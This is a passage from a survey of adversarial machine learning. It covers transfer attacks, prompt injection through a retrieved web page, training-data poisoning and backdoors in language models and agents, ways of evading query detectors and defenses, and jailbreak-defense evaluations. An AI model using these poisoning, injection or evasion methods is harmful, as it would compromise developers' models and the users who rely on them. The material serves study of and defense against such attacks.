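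An attacker often needs only data similar to the training data. Biggio and colleagues compared an attacker with perfect knowledge to one who knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a copy on their own small dataset. The second attacker could still evade neural networks and support vector machines, another common type of classifier, with high probability.

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), Li, Guo and Chen showed that a few dozen images of the right general kind can be enough to build an attack, without querying the target or using its training data. They trained small networks to reconstruct the images, then used those networks as surrogates for the target. The attack reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.4%, about as low as an attack built on a ready-made face-recognition network did.

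The wrong kind of data can seriously hinder an attack, as it did when Lowd and Meek's spammer used the Reuters word list and when GuidedRay used pictures of unrelated classes.

How much data an attacker needs is an open question. Suya and colleagues found no attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker starts with plenty of data that only partly matches the target's, so there is no good measurement of how much the photo service's customer would gain from a hundred thousand web pictures. Papernot and colleagues' traffic-sign test provides only weak evidence, because the surrogate that did at least as well as the others started with 500 images instead of 1,000 but also had a different architecture.

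The value of knowing the features depends on the system. Anyone attacking an image classifier already knows that its inputs are pixels. For a fraud detector, even the full set of parameters is of little use to someone who doesn't know the features. The table has no row for knowledge of the features because no test covered here isolates its effect.

Knowing the defense made the largest difference, but mainly because defensive distillation only hid the target's gradients, and an attacker who knew this could recover them with a small fix. Papernot and colleagues' attack got past similar defenses without such a fix because it takes its gradients from the surrogate, which those defenses don't affect.

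### Attacks on fine-tuned versions of public models

For many targets today, the most valuable thing to know is which public model the developer started from. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this on a web-searching chat application that they ran themselves. By asking it eight questions, they identified the underlying model as one version of Phi-3-mini. They then downloaded that version and used its gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model follow whatever instruction the string surrounds. They put the string on a web page around an instruction to promote an invented cryptocurrency, and the application promoted it after retrieving the page.

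That application ran the public model unchanged, but many companies fine-tune the model first, which changes its parameters. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inputs built on a public model keep their effect after fine-tuning. The test was meant to prove that one model descends from another, but it is also relevant to attacks.

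They ask a model to pick something at random, such as a letter from a to z. They then search for a string of text that makes the public model pick one particular letter. A plain request for the letter "c" would work on any model, so they favor strings that work on the public model but not on an unrelated one. Finally, they give many such strings to the model under test and count how often it picks the intended letter. An unrelated model should do so about once in 26 tries.

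The strings kept some effect on every fine-tuned version. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on school math problems, the probability of getting such a result by chance was around 10⁻²²⁵, even when the researchers could see only the text of the replies. After fine-tuning on two collections of general instructions, it was about 10⁻⁵. For models that accept images, Chen and colleagues optimized the pixels of an image instead and got probabilities below 10⁻²⁰⁰. They didn't need an unrelated model to filter the images, because images optimized from random noise rarely transfer to other models, which fits the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer.

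Such tiny probabilities are strong evidence that two models are related, but they don't mean that an attack will work reliably. With 100 strings, an unrelated model would pick the intended letter about four times. The probability of 15 matches by chance is about seven in a million, close to the results for general instructions, but the other 85 strings would still have failed. The attacker who prepares a forbidden photograph on the photo service's public base model therefore has to worry about both which model the company chose and how the company fine-tuned it.

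## What changes if the attacker can alter the training data?

An attacker who can write to the training data can create a weakness in the target model. Read access helps an attacker build a better surrogate, but they still have to find a weakness that the target model already has. Many people have only read or write access. For example, anyone can download a public image collection that they can't edit, or post a comment on a web page without knowing which models will train on it.

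The naive Bayes spam filter is a simple example. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages and gives each word the weight

log [ (s + 1) / (l + 1) ],

where s and l are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages that contain the word. A spammer invents a word, puts it in 99 harmless newsletters and waits for the recipients to mark them as legitimate. Then s is 0 and l is 99, so the word's weight is log(1/100), or −4.6. A spam message that scores 10 above the threshold will pass once it contains three such words. The spammer already knows which words to use, so they need neither gradients nor queries. However, they have to act before the filter's next training run, and they can't correct a mistake until the one after that.

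### General damage, chosen inputs and backdoors

Indiscriminate poisoning reduces a model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor affects any input that contains a trigger, such as an invented word or a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text after corrupting a known share q of its tokens. The models' perplexity on clean text, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text, rose by roughly C · qᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If C and a stay the same, an attacker facing ten times as much data must corrupt ten times as many tokens to do the same damage.

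A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives the trigger, so its owner may not notice anything wrong. The attacker therefore gains nothing from altering the training data alone and also needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input later. Someone who has planted a backdoor in the photo service's model still has to add the pattern to the forbidden photograph and upload it. Anthropic points out that an attacker can also leave the trigger on web pages, so that a backdoored model becomes useless whenever it retrieves one of them.

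An attacker who poisons the training data needs no access after training if the victim's own inputs contain the trigger. The triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) were file paths containing the word "anthropic", which could plausibly occur on Anthropic's own machines.

### When the attacker can't choose the labels

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker alters examples and gives them false labels. They might put a yellow square on pictures of dogs and label them "cat". The square is then the only consistent clue to the label, so the model learns to rely on it.

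In a clean-label attack, the examples keep their correct labels, perhaps because the developer's own staff assign them. The attacker can put the square on pictures of real cats, but the model can recognize those cats without the square, so it may not learn to rely on it. To make that more likely, the attacker can distort the cats so that they are harder to recognize, or design a trigger that produces activity in the network similar to what a cat produces. The spammer's newsletters are also a clean-label attack, since they are legitimate mail. They work without these extra steps because a naive Bayes filter weighs each word separately, even when other words are enough to classify the message.

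*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the smallest share of training images that various attacks must poison to succeed more than 90% of the time. BadNets, an early dirty-label attack, needs 7%, while the clean-label attacks Label-Consistent and Narcissus need 0.40% and 0.05%. Clean-label attacks therefore don't always need more poison, but they need more preparation. In the same comparison, Label-Consistent can't work without data, and Narcissus depends on the type of model. According to another *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, clean-label attacks are also the more realistic threat, but few of those papers tested them.

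### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could get altered examples into a real dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then some domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the listed address.

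For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or 0.1% of a newer collection, COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already that exposed on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it. To check whether people still downloaded such collections, the researchers bought a few domains from each and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

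The researchers served no poisoned images and found no sign that anyone else had used the attack. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader detect a changed image.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that already named the label they wanted and replaced the pictures. They tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a model mislabel one chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Replacing the same number made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Although the attacker couldn't choose the labels, this wasn't a clean-label attack, because the new pictures didn't match their captions and nobody checked whether they did.

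An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They added that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures.

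### The study with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight setups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

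Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behavior that researchers can measure without further training. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors also appeared after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

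Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

The spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. The invented word's weight is −4.6 whether the filter trains on a million messages or a billion, because no ordinary message contains the word and so more clean mail provides no evidence against it. In a neural network, however, later training can weaken what the model learned earlier. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

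### A fixed count and a fixed percentage

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, so the number of poisoned documents grows with the dataset. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1% of a dataset with T tokens is 0.001 × T / 1,680 documents, while 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens regardless of the dataset's size.

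| Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in minutes. Six million would require an organization with many accounts or websites. Large models are safer if attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because fewer people can do it. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, large models are more exposed, because developers collect data from more places while the attacker's task stays the same. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens.

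Anthropic says that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their text into the dataset, and that someone sure of getting one page included could make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of getting text in through website comments. Of about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived an open developer's quality filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance of getting a comment through on a random page, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through.

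Most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skips such pages would have to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive, or 150 million for 6 million to survive. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them may not have the same effect as 250 long documents.

### Do other backdoors need more?

Producing gibberish is an easy behavior to teach, and the 2025 study did not put its pretrained models through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues attempted the harder task of making an agent that types commands on a user's computer download and run the attacker's program, even after three further stages of training on clean data.

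The researchers poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. With the file-path trigger, their largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. That second rate was only 13.1% for the smallest model. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every setting they tried, though they ran each of those settings only once. They tested nothing between 250 documents and the full amount for the largest model with this trigger, so the number needed could be anywhere in that range.

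The result depended heavily on how the documents were written. The rate over 32 attempts was 92.7% when they stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software fix, but 3.2% when they showed conversations in which an assistant gives the malicious command.

Planted opinions did not last as well. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens with text that favored one brand over another. Their largest model's preference for the favored brand rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

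Attackers who can reach the fine-tuning data need fewer examples, but the number still depends on the behavior. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an agent secretly use a tool. No run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

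Adding clean data to poisoned data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users'.

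They explain this with a simple regression. Weight a is how strongly the copy associates German with the number task, and weight b is how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the poisoned data determines only a + b. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German instruction, so they push a toward zero and leave b to account for the German. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss the backdoor.

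The share of poisoned data may still affect how strong a trigger must be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a trigger that appears in a share π of one class's training examples. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) in a linear model and as π^(−1/4) in a simple model that learns its own features. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the linear model but only 10 times as strong in the other. The theory thus explains why diluting poisoned data with clean data protects modern networks poorly, but it doesn't predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples is always enough.

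### What the poisoner has to know

An attacker who poisons the training data can succeed while knowing very little about the model. Carlini and colleagues assumed the attacker knew only the published list of addresses. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study didn't know the architecture, the tokenizer, the rest of the data or the format of the assistant's conversations. The backdoor still worked because the attacker only has to state a rule in the data, and the developer's own training builds it into the model.

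More knowledge lets the attacker use less poison or a subtler trigger. Feng and colleagues design their trigger on a surrogate model, using the attacker's own small dataset, and report success rates of at least 90% after poisoning 0.01% of the training data or less. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) can read a released dataset and uses a public encoder to choose which pictures to alter, but knows nothing about the model that will train on them.

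Some attacks depend on knowing the model. The German number lists contain no German, and earlier work found that such hidden traits pass only between copies of the same base model. Clarke and colleagues got a similar effect without a shared base model by training models on obsolete bird names. After training on 600 obsolete names given to Michael and 20,000 current names given to others, one model answered 71.9% of Michael's questions in a 19th-century manner.

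### Private records and public text

Many organizations expose only a small part of their training data to outsiders. If a bank trains a fraud detector on its own records, a customer can influence only their own transactions, and bank staff or later complaints determine the labels. Such a customer cannot carry out attacks that require 7% of the data. The photo service's customer is in a similar position if the company retrains on uploaded pictures that its own moderators labeled.

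Even one part in 100,000 of a hundred million transactions is 1,000 records, which would be enough to plant some of the backdoors in language models. But those results come from text, so they don't establish how many records an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a fraud detector.

When a model is trained on public web text, anyone can publish a page that the developer may later collect. Further training on private data doesn't necessarily remove the risk. If the photo company fine-tunes a public model on its own pictures, its customers can't alter those pictures, but a stranger may have poisoned the public model years earlier. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training on clean data, but most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model did not.

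## Does secrecy protect a system, and what protects it without secrecy?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers have since applied his principle to computer systems. For the photo company, the principle means assuming that attackers will find out which public model it started from, how it changed that model and what defenses it runs.

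Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow a developer to keep a small secret, as long as the developer can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. Random noise that the system generates anew for every input meets both conditions. A fixed list of random numbers that the system adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

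A model's parameters make a poor key by this standard. To replace leaked parameters, the company would have to train a new network, which would probably share many of the old one's weaknesses, since attacks often transfer between networks trained on the same data. Attackers can also use a model's answers to extract a simple model exactly or to train a useful copy of a more complicated one.

Researchers usually test defenses against white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system. A defense that stops them also stops attackers who know less, but the reverse isn't true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that full access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Both arguments assume that the tester has found the best attack possible with full access, and testers often haven't.

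### The case for secrecy

Most people who might attack the photo service will never see its parameters. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, go further and claim that real-world attackers can't get white-box access at all. That is wrong for open models, which anyone can download, but it is a fair description of outsiders who face a closed service. The defense in *PubDef* (2023) is meant to stop these outsiders, who prepare their attacks on public models. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that white-box security is the final goal, but that protection against less informed attackers is valuable until someone achieves it.

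Carlini and colleagues accept that protecting one spam filter from outsiders calls for a different test than measuring the worst case for a self-driving car, but they see no justification for tests in which the attacker doesn't know a defense exists.

Secrecy can also make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 in 2018, and few people would pay that to get one photograph past a moderator. But later label-only attacks reached easier goals with fewer than a hundred queries, and an attack that transfers from a public model needs none. A company that relies on high costs to deter attackers has to keep checking whether anyone has found a cheaper method.

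### Defenses that only hide the gradient

Defensive distillation looked strong in white-box tests because it made the gradient useless, and many later defenses had the same flaw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses presented as robust to white-box attacks, all accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients.

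Some of these defenses clean the picture with a step that has no usable gradient. To attack them, Athalye and colleagues generalized the trick of ignoring such a step. The attacker runs the defense unchanged to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function with similar results. Using the smooth function for the output as well worked much worse or not at all, presumably because the attacker is then optimizing against a different system.

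Other defenses randomly change the picture or the network. The attacker uses expectation over transformation against them, averaging over their random changes instead of over camera angles.

A few defenses pass the picture through a long loop, such as a search for the most similar natural-looking image. The gradient through so many repeated steps shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that

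g(h(z)) = h(z),

and then searches over z instead of over pixels. The loop no longer changes anything, so the attacker can do without its gradient.

These methods defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen. Athalye and colleagues tested four of the broken defenses on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and found that they kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network, which doesn't hide its gradient, kept 47% at the same budget.

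Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- one large step beats many small ones;
- an attack without the gradient beats one that uses it;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate;
- the attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget.

The last sign is the clearest, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with another one. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that although a test that shows one of the signs is probably flawed, a test can also be flawed without showing any of them.

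Carlini and colleagues insist on testing a defense with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs to beat that particular defense. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defenses, so surviving them at their usual settings is weak evidence that a new defense works.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers of defenses for language models have largely ignored this lesson. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers usually test such defenses with fixed lists of known attacks or with a generic optimizer, and for most of these 12 they had reported attack success rates near zero.

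Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: white-box access, queries that return the model's scores, and queries that return only text. They give the attacker plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to find out whether each defense works, not how much computing it takes to break.

They used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes an input, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training on the results gradually makes it a better attacker. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising inputs from a growing pool, another model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the attack stops after 800 queries. In the fourth attack, more than 500 people took part in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.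 They could watch the model's reasoning and tool use, but they didn't know which model it was or that it might have a defense.

The table gives the highest success rate that automated attacks reached against each defense. Where the researchers tried several models, the table uses the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exceptions are MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

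| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
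| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a detector model can still repeat a hidden key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden dummy task | Search | 95% |

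The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the defenses. *SoK*, a 2026 review of 272 studies of prompt security, found that measured attack success also depends on the model, the settings and whoever judges the replies. But changing the judge couldn't plausibly turn success rates above 90% into the near-zero rates that most designers had reported.

PIGuard was the most effective defense, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% with no defense to 39%. The attack's success also varied by model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense and in 47% to 81% with one. A standard attack from a public test collection had never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look immune.

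Tests of the defense MELON come close to measuring how much secrecy helps. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had its paper and code succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

As a group, people did better than the search in the 29 scenarios that both tried. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

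Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on prompts unreliable because small changes in wording can change a model's behavior unpredictably, and they generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. They didn't measure this unreliability directly. They ran the gradient attack against only one defense, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Gradient attacks can also take far more attempts. As its designers ran it, Greedy Coordinate Gradient tests 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, 256,000 in total, to optimize 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

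This weakens the assumption that a white-box test is always the hardest for a system to pass. Access to the parameters doesn't make a tester less capable, since they can still run a search or write prompts by hand. But a tester who uses only gradients may miss failures that an outsider finds by reading the replies. Keeping the parameters secret therefore probably protects a chatbot less than it protects an image classifier.

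### Returning less, or returning something false

Attackers who rely on queries need far more of them if the service returns only a label. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, recommends rounding or hiding confidence scores that users don't need. It also warns that attackers can still estimate the scores by submitting similar inputs and observing whether the answer changes, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

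The service can instead keep returning scores but falsify them. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe an earlier method, AAA, that alters the margin, which is the lead of the top label over the next one. An attacker tries to push the margin L below zero. In its simplest form, AAA reports

2·⌊L/τ⌋·τ + τ − L

instead of L, where τ is a constant and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who gets the margin down from 5 to 4 sees it rise, and discards a change that was working. The label stays the same, so honest users don't get any wrong answers.

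An attacker who knows about AAA can reverse the usual rule and keep the changes that seem to make the attack worse. Fu and colleagues' own defense tries to prevent this by dividing the range of margins into many narrow bands. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in every other band and rises in the rest. The attacker can't tell which kind of band the picture is in, so neither rule works for long.

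Fu and colleagues tested this with four versions of the Square Attack on 1,000 photographs that the WideResNet-50 network had classified correctly. The attacker had 2,500 queries and could change each color value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defense | Accuracy under the standard attack | Lowest accuracy under any version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to the input | 53.3% | 53.1% |
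| AAA, simplest form | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% accuracy is weaker evidence for the defense than it seems. It was measured against a version of the attack that sometimes accepts an apparently worse picture to avoid getting stuck. That version is weak, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, and someone may well design a better attack for this defense.

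The attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense has no effect on such attacks. The best attack here fooled this network on 39% of pictures. At the same limit of 0.05 and with at most 1,000 queries, Shukla and colleagues' label-only attack fooled two other networks more often.

### Limits on queries and accounts

A rate limit slows an attack without making any single query less useful. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. These figures are illustrative, but the same arithmetic works for attacks whose query counts researchers have measured.

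| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a public model | 0 before the final input | No delay | No delay |
| Nasr and colleagues' search, median successes | 13 to 110 | Under 2 hours | About a minute |
| Ilyas and colleagues, all scores | 11,550 | 8 days | 2 hours |
| Jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, upper figure | 800,000 | 18 months | 6 days |
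| Ilyas and colleagues, labels only | 2.7 million | 5 years | 19 days |

The last column assumes the attacker can split the work evenly across accounts. To counter this, OWASP suggests capping the total from all accounts, or checking identities to make new accounts harder to open. A cap on the total also affects honest customers, and even a strict limit does little against the attacks in the top two rows.

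A ban forces the attacker to open another account, but the company has to recognize the attack first. We can't tell from the UK AI Security Institute's result how many accounts a real attacker would have lost, because the institute's accounts were exempt from banning.

### Recognizing an attack in progress

Most query attacks submit thousands of nearly identical pictures. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, looks for this pattern. It rounds the pixel values, turns short stretches of the picture into fingerprints and compares them with fingerprints from earlier queries. If enough of them match, it flags the query. It compares queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker.

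In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues found a way around such detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how the attacker first probes the detector to learn how much random noise makes two similar pictures look unrelated, then adds that much noise to every query. The attacker must be able to tell when the detector has caught a query, for instance because the service rejects it, so flagging queries silently would make the probing harder.

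Lee and colleagues tried this evasion on Blacklight. On ImageNet photographs, it succeeded in 35% of attempts when they combined it with HopSkipJump and in 55% with the Boundary Attack. It never succeeded on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The successful HopSkipJump attacks took about 23,000 queries on average, compared with 20,000 to 24,000 without a detector, so evading Blacklight required almost no extra queries when it worked.

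Their own detector adds a secret random offset before rounding, and sometimes rounds up at random, so an attacker can't easily predict which changes will alter a fingerprint. The offset meets Carlini and colleagues' standard for a good secret because the company can replace it at any time. After 15 similar queries, the detector checks whether the model's scores depend on earlier scores. An attack steadily pushes the right label's score down, while similar but harmless queries, such as frames from a security camera, show no such pattern in their scores.

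In tests with five attacks on ImageNet, the new detector caught nearly all the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Blacklight caught 91% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones, most of them camera frames. Feng and colleagues' evasion never succeeded against the new detector within 50,000 queries. Lee and colleagues ran these evasion tests themselves, on only 20 pictures from each collection. Twenty failures out of twenty are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

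Because of false alarms, a company couldn't automatically ban every customer such a detector flags. If a service receives a million harmless pictures a day, a 6% false alarm rate would flag 60,000 of them. The test stream contained an unusual number of camera frames, so the rate might be lower in practice, but even 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day.

If it could, an attack of 20,000 queries would use up more than 400 accounts, because the detector recognized attacks on ImageNet after about 45 queries on average. That is feasible for someone who can open accounts automatically, but not for someone who has to show identification each time. The detector does not affect an attacker who prepares the picture on a public model and submits it once.

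### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool, so it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for those that make the loss small after the attacker's best move:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ].

In practice, the developer attacks each picture in a training batch with projected gradient descent on the current network, then updates the parameters so the network classifies the altered pictures correctly. A seven-step attack needs seven gradient computations and the update needs one more, so this takes about eight times as much work as ordinary training.

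Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, every weight has size 0.01, and the attacker may change every input by 0.01. An example has a margin of 0.5, half of it from 100 strong inputs and half from the 9,900 weak ones. The attacker can lower the margin by 0.01 through the strong inputs and by 0.99 through the weak ones. This brings it to −0.5, so the classifier gets the example wrong.

If training sets the weak inputs' weights to zero, the margin without an attack falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But the attacker can now lower it by only 0.01, so the margin under attack rises from −0.5 to 0.24. The classifier no longer uses many small clues that were useful but easy to manipulate. Losing them is one reason adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared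 with 95% for Athalye and colleagues' ordinary network.

By 2024, the best networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of such defenses, kept a little over 70% accuracy under attack at a budget of about 8 out of 255, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network. An attacker with full access could still fool these networks on more than a quarter of these tiny pictures.

Meymani and Razavi-Far combine nine networks. They first train one on ordinary pictures, four on fast gradient sign attacks and four on projected gradient descent attacks. They report more than 90% accuracy on unaltered pictures and better resistance than earlier combinations of this kind. They argue that the system doesn't hide its gradient, because its accuracy falls steadily as the attack gets stronger. This is some evidence, but Popovic and colleagues warn that such signs aren't conclusive.

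Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained on small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to changes whose size is measured in another way. The attacks used in training also have to adapt to the network as it learns. The defenses Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign relied on attacks prepared with fixed recipes, and new attacks beat all three almost every time. KataGo's developers kept adding positions that had fooled the program to its training, but even that couldn't stop newly trained adversaries.

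### A guarantee within a radius

Some models have a mathematical proof that no small change to the input can alter their answer. The most widely used way to get such a proof for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise at each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

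Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. The system's answer can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)].

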